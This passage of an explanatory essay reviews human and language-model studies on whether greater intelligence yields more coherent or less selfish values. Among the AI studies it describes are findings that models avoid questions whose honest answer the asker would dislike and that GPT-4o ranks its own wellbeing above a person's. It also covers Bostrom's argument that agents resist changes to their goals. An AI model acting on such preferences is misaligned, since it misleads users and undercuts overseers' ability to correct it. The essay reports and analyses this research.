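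Attention is another rival explanation. Someone who rushes through an IQ test will probably rush through a list of lotteries too, and do badly on both. Choi and colleagues found almost no correlation between how long participants took and how consistent their choices were (−0.075), but people can take a long time without paying attention. In *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015) had one group do 60 to 90 minutes of taxing mental work while another watched relaxing videos. Both groups made choices about uncertain gains and losses before and after. The mental work made people's preferences less stable. It presumably didn't make anyone less intelligent in a lasting way, so consistency depends partly on a person's mental state at the time.

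Wealth could cause consistency, result from it, or both. In the Dutch data, households whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher for consistency had 15% to 19% more wealth. Choi and colleagues think better decisions lead to more wealth, and their result barely changed when they controlled for past income, attitudes to risk and several other factors. But managing savings also gives people practice at this kind of choice. To isolate the effect of intelligence, researchers would need to raise it in some people without changing anything else, and nobody knows how to do that.

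### Moral judgements

Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can pull a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. Many people approve of pulling the switch and disapprove of pushing. But people tend to judge pulling the switch more harshly if they consider the push first. The order of the two cases has no bearing on what is right, so a person whose verdict depends on it shows a kind of incoherence.

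Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected other academics and people outside universities, even though philosophers are trained to find inconsistencies and many of them know these cases well. The order also substantially influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

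The result about principles is more troubling. One plausible explanation is that the philosophers were being consistent. Someone who has just judged the push and the switch to be equally bad has a reason to reject any principle that treats them differently, while someone who saw them in the other order and judged them differently has a reason to accept one. Both people's principles fit their verdicts, but depend partly on the order in which they saw the cases. The same could happen to Dana. Which of the three ways to repair her circle she finds most natural may depend on whether she thinks first about Tom or about the job.

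In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) also tested the effect of wording, using a version of a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a disease threatens 600 people. In the original experiment, 72% of participants preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to a gamble with the same expected result. When participants were told instead that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it. Wording and order influenced philosophers no less than other academics. Making some participants wait and encouraging them to think about different versions of the scenario and different ways of describing it didn't reduce the effects. An earlier draft, *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, reported that even high levels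 of academic expertise didn't seem to help. A guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, reports that later studies have confirmed the findings about order.

These studies compare people by training, and philosophers and other professors are probably all well above average in intelligence. The comparison with people outside universities comes closer to a test of intelligence, but nobody gave the participants an IQ test. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West measured cognitive ability in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008) and found it unrelated to many well-known biases, including the effect of wording, when each person saw only one version of a problem. In earlier experiments, where the same people saw both versions, those with higher ability were somewhat more consistent.

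Intelligence seems to help people remove a contradiction once they can see it, which may explain much of the evidence. The truckers could see their earlier answers on the list, but a philosopher who reads the trolley cases in one order can't see how she would have answered in the other, so she has no contradiction to correct. This explanation is incomplete, because ability also slightly helped the Dutch participants, whose contradictions were spread over 25 rounds and so were hard to see.

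Coherent judgements also don't guarantee that people will act on them. Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust surveyed 198 professors of ethics, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). About 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists reported eating such meat at their last evening meal, which was not reliably different from the other groups. The ethicists didn't clearly behave better on any of the eight topics studied, which included voting, charity and keeping in touch with one's mother. Their behaviour matched their stated views more closely than other professors' did on voting, but less closely on charity.

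Ethicists may hold themselves to higher standards than other people do, and so fall short of them while behaving like everyone else. If so, careful thought about a value can widen the gap between what a person says and what she does.

### Political opinions

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse measured how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinion on another, which he called constraint. The average association between opinions on different domestic issues was 0.53 among candidates for the United States Congress in 1958 and 0.23 among the general public. Many ordinary voters also gave different answers when interviewers asked the same questions two years later, and Converse concluded that a lot of them had no real opinion.

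Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) later found that averaging several questions on the same subject makes voters' opinions look considerably more stable, so some of the instability Converse observed was noise in single survey questions. Converse also compared the public with people who work in politics, who differ from the public in interest and experience as well as ability.

Constraint differs from logical consistency. Many people in one American party want both lower taxes and stricter limits on abortion, but someone who wants lower taxes and no limits on abortion isn't contradicting herself. Converse thought that people often learn from others which opinions go together. Political knowledge may therefore make people's opinions more predictable, by teaching them what their side thinks, without making their values more coherent.

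A more worrying possibility is that able people use their ability to defend their side's views. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* with a problem about reading data. In a version worked through in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, which uses invented data, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. It rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. The cities with gun control did better, because crime rose in about 75% of them and in about 84% of the others. People who compare only 223 with 107 may wrongly conclude that gun control increases crime.

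Kahan and colleagues gave people the same numbers, described as results for either a skin cream or gun control. People who were good with numbers did much better than the rest on the skin cream version. On the gun control version, answers split along political lines, most of all among those who were best with numbers. The researchers concluded that these people worked hard on the problem when they disliked the obvious answer but accepted that answer when they liked it. If that were generally true, intelligence would make people's political views both more coherent and less accurate.

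The finding hasn't held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one successful independent replication, six failures and three mixed results. Among the failures, Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found that people favoured answers that suited them, but those who were good with numbers did so no more than others. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no political bias among 1,114 people who read data about the pandemic.

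The original researchers had replied that the failures might come from small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues then recruited 2,355 Americans from a representative panel, which one of the original researchers had confirmed would meet the criticism, and gave each person one of five topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the data correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Those who were better with numbers were more accurate, and their advantage was the same size whether or not the right answer suited them. On gun control alone, the bias was about 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half, the opposite of the original pattern, though that difference could be due to chance.

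Across the five topics, the most numerate people got more answers right than the least numerate, but favoured their own side about as much. Intelligence therefore doesn't seem to make partisans more biased, or at least not nearly as much as some have feared. It doesn't seem to make them impartial either.

### Beyond the human range

In these results, consistency in choices about money rises gently with intelligence, but the tests are too easy to show whether minds far more intelligent than ours would be perfectly consistent. In *GARP for Kids* (2001), Harbaugh, Krause and Berry found that seven-year-olds contradicted themselves more than older children when choosing between bundles of snacks, but that eleven-year-olds did about as well as university students. Once people score near the top of a test, it can't measure much further improvement or show whether they would stay consistent on harder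 problems.

A more intelligent mind would probably face harder problems, because it would see more options. If Dana can think of 10 ways to deal with Tom's mistake, she has 45 pairs to compare. If she can think of 1,000, she has 499,500. Even if greater intelligence cut her error rate from one pair in a hundred to one in ten thousand, her expected number of errors would rise from less than one to about fifty. She could avoid this by scoring each option with a utility function, but then she would need to decide how much weight to give honesty relative to loyalty, and nothing in the research suggests that more intelligent people find that easier.

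The people in these studies are also very alike. They have the same kind of brain, grew up among other people, and differ much less in intelligence than people might differ from an advanced AI. If slightly more able Danes and truck drivers show slightly fewer inconsistencies, that is weak evidence about a mind with a different structure and history. Such a mind might have no inconsistencies, or kinds that no human has.

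The discouraging results are no easier to extend. The order in which philosophers read two cases may affect their judgements because of a limit that has little to do with intelligence. Nobody can forget the first case and then read the two in the other order to see whether their answer changes. A mind that could do this could find contradictions in its own judgements that even the best philosopher can only learn about from experiments on other people.

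## Whether more capable AI systems have more coherent values

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, in every order, and start each conversation with no memory of the last, which avoids one limit of the human studies. They can also compare models that differ far more in ability than people do. One study below includes models with 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Because models learn from human writing, their choices probably reflect human values to some extent.

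Models are still imperfect evidence about people. Developers often train large and small models on different text and with different feedback, so if a large model contradicts itself less, the cause could be its ability or its training. A model also learns from millions of authors who disagree with each other, while Dana's values come from one life. And when researchers say that a model "prefers" something, they mean only that it tends to choose it, which may be much less than Dana means when she says she values honesty.

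### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

The best-known evidence that values become more coherent comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then showed models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually repeated each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the outcomes. They report results for 18 open models, which anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (Their appendix lists 28 open models.)

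A model may choose the kayak over $10 on some attempts and not on others, so a plain ranking can't describe its choices. The researchers instead gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The model then behaves as if it drew one utility from each curve and chose the outcome with the higher number. The probability that it chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

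where Φ converts a number into a probability. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1.0, the $10 has a mean of 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.32. The means differ by 0.8, and the square root of 0.64 is also 0.8, so the formula predicts that the model will choose the kayak 84% of the time. A computer finds the means and variances that best match a model's choices, and the researchers then check how well these numbers predict choices that they left out of the fitting.

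As models became larger, the predictions became more accurate and circular preferences became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes had circular preferences. Random answers would give 25%, because two of the eight possible answer patterns for three comparisons are circular. The larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

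These rankings weren't just a product of the wording. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ranked outcomes similarly in seven languages, with typing errors, with other labels in place of "A" and "B", and in the middle of a long software task. The rankings also partly predicted answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

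A model can avoid many circles with only a rough sense of what is good and bad. Almost any sensible ranking puts the asteroid at the bottom, whereas Dana's circle involved three things she cared about to a similar degree. The researchers concentrated on pairs with similar fitted utilities, which probably made the test harder than random pairs would have. Even so, a low rate of circles over a very wide range of outcomes doesn't show that a model can consistently rank outcomes of similar value.

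The study may also mistake an inability to rank two options for indifference between them. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and always took the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret picking the first option as indifference, so they average the two orders and record a 50–50 split, which improves the fit for many models. But GPT-4o could instead have a preferential gap, like someone who can't rank the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Adding a single dollar might distinguish indifference from a gap, but changing the offer by thousands can't, and the fitted formula treats any gap as a tie. The study is therefore better evidence that larger models avoid circular preferences than that they can compare every pair of options.

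### Newer models and choices with consequences

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked, whereas choices in the previous study had no consequences. The models ranged in capability from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. In one experiment, they chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. In another, they chose which of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from Quora. In a third, they chose between professional tasks and then began work. The researchers soon cut off the work to save money, but the models had no way to predict this when they chose.

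More capable models again had fewer circular preferences, and their preferences were stronger. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was limited to imaginary outcomes or older models. Developers wouldn't want some of these preferences. For example, all 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't like.

Two other studies also found orderly rankings. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting across seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. But the paper is mainly about a gap between these utilities and what the models do. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose between investment portfolios, and their transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 for Qwen 3 8B to a perfect 1.000 for Llama 3.1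 70B and OpenAI's frontier models.

The same models passed the test for circles but failed another test of consistency, called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that adding a third option not change the relative preference between the first two. If Dana would rather report Tom than cover for him, she should still prefer reporting him to covering for him after learning that she could also send an anonymous note.

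### One ranking or several

A model's answers may form a circle for a different reason than Dana's preferences do. Suppose a model has learned from three authors, each of whom holds one of the three orders that would repair Dana's circle, and each author's order is equally likely to determine any given answer. Two of the three authors put honesty above loyalty, two put loyalty above promotion, and two put promotion above honesty. The model's most common answers to these three comparisons then form Dana's circle, even though none of the authors had circular preferences.

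*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) suggests that a language model can have several conflicting rankings of the same options. Seven open models were repeatedly asked which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete, so no single ranking fits all three choices. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking with random noise. For the car dilemmas, the best mixture amounted to about one ranking for Gemma 4 31B and almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

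It is less clear that these rankings represent different values. The researchers needed the equivalent of about 4.5 rankings to describe Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about half-lives, even though those questions have correct answers. Perhaps the model used several rules of thumb or made several kinds of mistake. If so, the rankings behind its moral choices might also be rules of thumb. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings.

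Their test for a single ranking is also stricter than a search for circles. To pass, a model that chooses X over Y 84% of the time and Y over Z 60% of the time must choose X over Z at least 84% of the time. This follows if every option's utility is equally noisy, but Mazeika and colleagues allow some utilities to be noisier than others. For example, let X have a mean of 2 and Y a mean of 1, each with a variance of 0.5, and let Z have a mean of 0 and a variance of 15.5. Their formula then gives 84% for X over Y, 60% for Y over Z, and only 69% for X over Z. These choices fail the test but don't form a circle. GPT-OSS 20B's choices about the athlete, the executive and the old woman are stronger evidence against a single ranking because they form a circle, which the formula can produce only by chance.

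Combining a model's answers can also make it look more coherent than it is. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), researchers asked models to choose between violations of different moral values in short stories. They found only weak or unstable orders within most sets of choices. When they combined a model's responses across sets, a transitive order appeared, but it matched none of the individual sets. This matters because, as Chawla and colleagues point out, a user normally receives one answer, not the average of many.

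A model that represents someone else's preferences also needs to be consistent about them. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked models for numerical judgements about what a person wants, and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. To be consistent, a model that estimates Dana would pay £30 for one coat and £20 for another should also estimate that she would swap the first for the second if given £10. The study tested how models describe people, not the models' own values, but an assistant that relied on these estimates could contradict itself about what Dana wants even if her preferences were consistent.

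### Making an outcome better by small steps

The philosophers object that a utility function can be fitted to almost any fixed set of choices. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) therefore tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues had used and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from worst to best. Versions of a recession, for example, would range from very deep to very mild. They had the models compare each version with the same 30 statements, 20 times per statement, with the version placed first half the time.

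This gave 3,000 curves per model, one for each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement. A curve shows how often the model chose the ladder's outcome over the statement at each of the seven steps. A curve passes if it never falls, because a model that chooses a moderate recession over some other misfortune should be at least as willing to choose a milder recession.

A large enough fall implies that a model's preferences are circular, like Dana's. For example, the model might choose the fifth step of a ladder over the fourth, the fourth over some other statement, and that statement over the fifth. When models compared the steps of a ladder directly with each other, they put them in the intended order 97.3% of the time on average.

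Across 16 configurations, which include some models twice, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. The table gives the scores for the models tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest GPT-5.4 | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4, the largest | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
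| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle model, Mini, did better than the largest one. Reasoning helped at every size, and even the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. But reasoning lowered the score of GLM-4.5 Hybrid by almost nine points. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model without a reasoning mode, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply emerge with scale. They suggest that Mini may have become more consistent because developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, but they didn't test this.

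The pass rate makes models look more erratic than they are, because a curve fails if it drops even slightly at any of its six steps. If each step had an independent 8% chance of a drop, about 61% of curves would pass, which is close to the actual average. By comparison, seven different numbers in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries.

Ajayi and colleagues also measured how well each curve fits the closest curve that moves in only one direction. The average was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit. If the curves that passed count as perfect fits, the ones that failed averaged about 0.83. Most of those probably rose overall, with a few interruptions. However, the researchers call this a "bidirectional" fit, which may mean that a steadily falling curve also scores well. They also report that models usually answered decisively, so some of the drops may have been large.

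A high pass rate can also mislead, because a model that always makes the same choice never reverses it and so passes with a flat curve. A flat curve can be reasonable, since even the deepest recession is better than an asteroid strike. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but its average curve was notably flat. With reasoning on, only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share in the study. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which may have made them easier for it to follow, although people and another model checked them.

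Further training seems to matter a great deal. A version of GLM-4.5 that had only learned to predict text scored 10.1%, against 79.5% for the version trained further. The gap probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers read the first model's preferences from its internal probabilities, which can record drops too small to show up in 20 answers. Still, if much of the gap is real, developers make models more consistent through deliberate training, and the consistency isn't simply a by-product of ability.

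Scores varied by subject too. Without reasoning, an average of 68% of curves passed on life and species, compared with 38% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest this is because models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from. That is plausible, but the study has only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, so a few awkward statements could explain the difference.

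### How systems fail

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein thinks that greater intelligence makes behaviour less coherent, which he calls the hot mess theory of intelligence. In 2023 he tested it by surveying 14 people he knew, all with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Some of them drew up a list of 60 animals and other organisms, well-known people, organisations and AI models. Five then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, roughly how well a single set of goals explained each entry's behaviour. Within each category, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

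The survey collected the opinions of a few researchers, whose rankings of intelligence were similar but whose rankings of coherence differed widely. Sohl-Dickstein points out that intelligent behaviour may look incoherent because it is harder to understand. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but people can explain less of what it does. He describes the survey as a pilot, and it was useful mainly for suggesting something to measure.

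He and others measured it in Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models tasks with known targets, usually at least 30 times each, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average attempt is from the target. Variance is how much the attempts differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if a system makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all of its error comes from inconsistency.

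Suppose a program writes code that passes every test on 80% of its attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average result is 0.8 and the target is 1. Its squared bias is 0.2², or 0.04, and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The total error is the sum of these, 0.20, and the error-incoherence is the variance's share of that total, 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8.

A better program passes half of the tests every time and the other half on 90% of attempts. For the tests it sometimes fails, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. Averaged over all the tests, they are 0.005 and 0.045, so the total error is 0.05 and the error-incoherence is 0.045 / 0.05 = 0.9. The better program makes a quarter as many errors, but inconsistency accounts for a larger share of them.

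This is partly arithmetic, because on a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. A program that improves from never passing to passing half the time therefore goes from 0 to 0.5, though few people would say it had become less coherent. A score of 0 is also ambiguous, because a program that fails in the same way every time might have the wrong goal or might just lack a skill.

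#### Longer reasoning and harder tasks

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, software problems and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every task. When models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance. The link between error-incoherence and the pass rate doesn't explain this, because models were less accurate on the questions that took them longer.

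Those questions may just have been harder. To check, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same science question or software problem. The longer attempts were more inconsistent but about as accurate. Differences between questions therefore can't fully explain the inconsistency, but this doesn't prove that extra thinking causes it. An attempt may become long because the model has already made a mistake and is trying to recover.

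When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This fits Ajayi and colleagues' finding that switching reasoning on usually helped. Letting a model think longer may make it more consistent, even though it is least consistent on the attempts where it happens to think longest.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest questions, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The larger models were more accurate on both. Errors on hard questions may become less consistent with size because a small model gets a hard question wrong in the same way every time, while a larger one sometimes finds the answer. If so, the rise in error-incoherence on hard questions would partly reflect improvement.

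The open-ended safety questions had no single target answer, so the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much these lists varied. Answers varied more when the reasoning was longer. But two answers can differ in content and still serve the same goal, much as Dana could protect Tom with a different excuse each day. Variation in what a system writes is therefore only indirect evidence about whether it has a stable aim.

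#### Training a model to be an optimiser

To study a system with a known goal, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface shaped like a long, narrow bowl. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned from 20,000 of the program's paths. Each network then took 2,048 steps by itself from each of thousands of starting points, with every step beginning where the last one ended.

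Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so inconsistency made up a growing share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The experiment shows that inconsistency can become the main problem even when a system's goal is simple and its training data are correct. But the networks learned only by copying correct steps, so they had no practice at recovering from their own mistakes, and small errors could build up. Developers also train current reasoning models by rewarding the results of whole attempts, which could teach a model to notice and correct its mistakes. The experiment didn't include this kind of training.

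#### Averaging over attempts

If inconsistency is random, averaging should reduce it. The average of E independent attempts has the same bias as one attempt but only 1/E of the variance, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose a system's numerical estimates have a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16. Averaging four attempts reduces the variance to 0.04, so the error falls from 0.20 to 0.08 and error-incoherence falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Averaging 16 attempts reduces the variance to 0.01, so the error falls to 0.05 and error-incoherence to 0.2.

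Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini. They collected 320 answers to each science question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while the bias stayed about the same. Averaging can't correct a mistake the model makes consistently, and neither can voting among different models if they all make it. Averaging also requires attempts that can be discarded, which is true of answers no one has acted on but not of emails already sent to the hospital board.

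The same distinction applies to values. If a model contradicts itself at random, repeating the question will reveal its usual answer, but if it has a settled circle of preferences like Dana's, asking again will only show the circle more clearly.

### Where the studies disagree

These studies measure different properties, and one model could do well on some and badly on others. Suppose the hospital asks a model 100 times whether Dana should report Tom, and it recommends reporting him 90 times. Mazeika and colleagues would record a clear preference and check whether it formed a circle with the model's preferences among other options. Ajayi and colleagues would make Tom's mistake gradually more serious and check that the model never became less likely to recommend reporting it. Chawla and colleagues would ask whether the other ten answers were noise or came from a second ranking that also shaped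 the model's other choices. Hägele and colleagues would need an agreed right answer before they could calculate an error.

The finding that models' failures are less consistent on long tasks is compatible with the finding that larger models have fewer circular preferences, because a system could rank outcomes with perfect consistency and still act erratically when it tries to bring one about. Both findings matter to someone worried about an AI system pursuing a fixed but harmful goal, since the harm depends on what the system aims at and how reliably it acts.

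The main disagreement is about whether greater capability makes preferences more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues tested many models, but the larger models also differed in their training. Ajayi and colleagues removed some of those differences by comparing three sizes within one family, but the training may still have differed, and three models are too few to establish a trend. Wang and colleagues tested newer models on choices that had consequences, and their results support the claim that more capable models have fewer circular preferences. More capable models probably contradict themselves less when they rank clearly different outcomes. There is much less reason to think capability alone makes them consistent about small differences, where further training and time to reason seem to matter at least as much.

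These results may not hold for the most capable current systems. Hägele and colleagues' models are more than a year old, and the strongest models that Wang, Ajayi and their colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, date from before mid-2026. If circles were already below 1% in the largest models of early 2025, newer models have little room to improve on that test, and harder tests like the ladders will be more informative.

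### Coherent values can still be bad ones

Mazeika and colleagues also used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates, meaning how much of one thing a model would give up for another. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the model may deny valuing some people's lives above others'. The exact ratios deserve little weight because they come from curves fitted to many artificial choices. But they show that a coherent ranking isn't necessarily one that people would endorse.

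The larger models' rankings were also more similar to each other, which the researchers attribute mainly to overlapping training text. Larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their strongly held preferences had been reversed, but the researchers found no sign in this that the models would actively resist such a change. Still, if a model ranks its own wellbeing above a person's, making it more coherent would only make it apply that ranking more reliably.

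## Whether self-interest weakens as intelligence grows

Someone could have perfectly coherent values and care only about herself. A test for contradictions can't show whether greater intelligence would make her less selfish, because that is a question about what she values.

The orthogonality thesis suggests that self-interest need not weaken as intelligence grows. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he argues that an agent could use this skill for almost any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on an island. The agent could also use it to benefit only itself. Bostrom draws support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Suppose Dana learns that covering for Tom puts patients at risk. On Hume's view, this will move her to act only if she already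 cares about patients, or about something else that their injuries would affect. If Hume is right, more knowledge can change how a selfish person pursues her aims but can't by itself give her unselfish ones.

Many philosophers reject Hume's view, but Bostrom thinks his thesis could be true even if they are right. An agent's selfish desires might be strong enough to override any moral belief. A very intelligent agent might never form the moral beliefs that would motivate it, or its mind might contain nothing much like beliefs and desires. Bostrom also allows some exceptions, such as an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid and so doesn't stay intelligent for long.

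The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes the name for suggesting a stronger claim, that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. A selfish genius could be possible even if almost every genius were kind, so we can't infer from the thesis whether self-interest usually weakens as intelligence grows.

Another of Bostrom's arguments is that an agent has a reason to resist changes to its goals, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. A selfish agent would therefore have a selfish reason not to become generous. One exception is that an agent may gain by making promise-keeping one of its final goals if others can inspect its goals and won't deal with it unless they can trust it. A selfish agent that did this would become somewhat less selfish out of self-interest.

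### Three reasons to expect a change

Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning tends to widen people's concern for others. People who live together have to justify their conduct to each other, and "it benefits me" persuades nobody else. They need reasons that would hold for anyone in the same position, and they then have trouble explaining why those reasons should apply only to their own family, nation or species. If Dana tells her colleagues to forgive Tom because anyone can have a bad month, she will struggle to refuse the same excuse from a technician she dislikes.

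This argument depends on people wanting to justify themselves to others consistently. Someone powerful enough not to need anyone's agreement could choose not to justify themselves at all. An egoist could also be consistent by saying that everyone should look after themselves.

A stronger view treats moral insight as part of intelligence, so that someone who doesn't understand why cruelty is wrong is to that extent less intelligent. For this to make intelligent people less selfish, there must be moral truths that reasoning can discover, and discovering them must motivate people. Bostrom replies that even if both are true, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to grasp moral truths. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and so prefers agony on a Tuesday to mild discomfort on any other day. Parfit considered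 this irrational, but the man might still be a brilliant planner. The dispute is partly about what "intelligence" means. Bostrom's narrower sense, skill at planning, is more useful for predicting what a powerful agent will do, because an agent that plans well is dangerous whether or not we call it intelligent.

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor argues that goals neither vary independently of intelligence nor all converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Her position depends on the premise that minds don't divide neatly into beliefs, which reasoning corrects, and values, which it leaves unchanged. One of her arguments is that people express their values in terms of how they understand the world, and intelligence changes that understanding.

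Self-interest is an example, because it depends on what someone takes the self to be. Parfit came to believe that a person's survival consists only in connections between memories, intentions and other mental states. He reported that he then cared less about his own future and more about other people. It is hard to say whether he had corrected a belief or changed a value. This argument of Taylor's depends on there being no satisfactory way to keep the old value unchanged under the new view, and she says she would change her mind about the argument if someone found one. She has other arguments, including that people who think more tend to notice similarities between cases and adjust their values to fit.

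She doesn't claim the changes are improvements, and notes that learning physics can lead people to think morality is fake. She guesses that values and intelligence are closer to locked together than to independent, but admits it is unclear what her guess measures. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, replied that aligning superintelligent systems still matters just as much, as long as they can end up with different values.

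### Cooperation among devils

Behaviour can also become more cooperative while motives stay the same. Dana might report Tom out of moral concern for the patients, or out of enlightened self-interest, because the hospital would eventually find out and blame her. Someone who saw only the report couldn't tell her motive.

Immanuel Kant relied on this difference in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he claimed that even a nation of devils could set up a state, as long as they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws to protect him but would secretly like to exempt himself. A well-designed constitution sets these private wishes against each other, so that the devils behave in public as if they didn't have them.

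The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this can work even without a state. Suppose Dana and another technician, Maya, are supposed to double-check each other's samples every week. Checking is tedious, but it is valuable to the person whose samples are checked. The numbers below measure how good the week is for each of them, by her own standards.

| | Maya checks | Maya doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
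| Dana checks | 3 each | Dana 0, Maya 5 |
| Dana doesn't check | Dana 5, Maya 0 | 1 each |

In a single week, Dana does better by not checking, whatever Maya does. The same is true of Maya, so if both are selfish they get 1 each when they could have had 3.

Now let *p* be the chance that they will work together for another week. Each follows a rule called grim trigger: check until the other fails to, then never check again. If Dana keeps checking, she can expect a total of 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² and so on, which adds up to 3 / (1 − *p*). If she stops now, she gets 5 this week and 1 in every later week, a total of 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*). Checking is at least as good for her when

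3 / (1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*)

which simplifies to *p* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. At *p* = 0.75 she can expect 12 from checking and 8 from stopping. At *p* = 0.25 she can expect 4 from checking and about 5.3 from stopping. She doesn't need to care about Maya at all for checking to be worthwhile.

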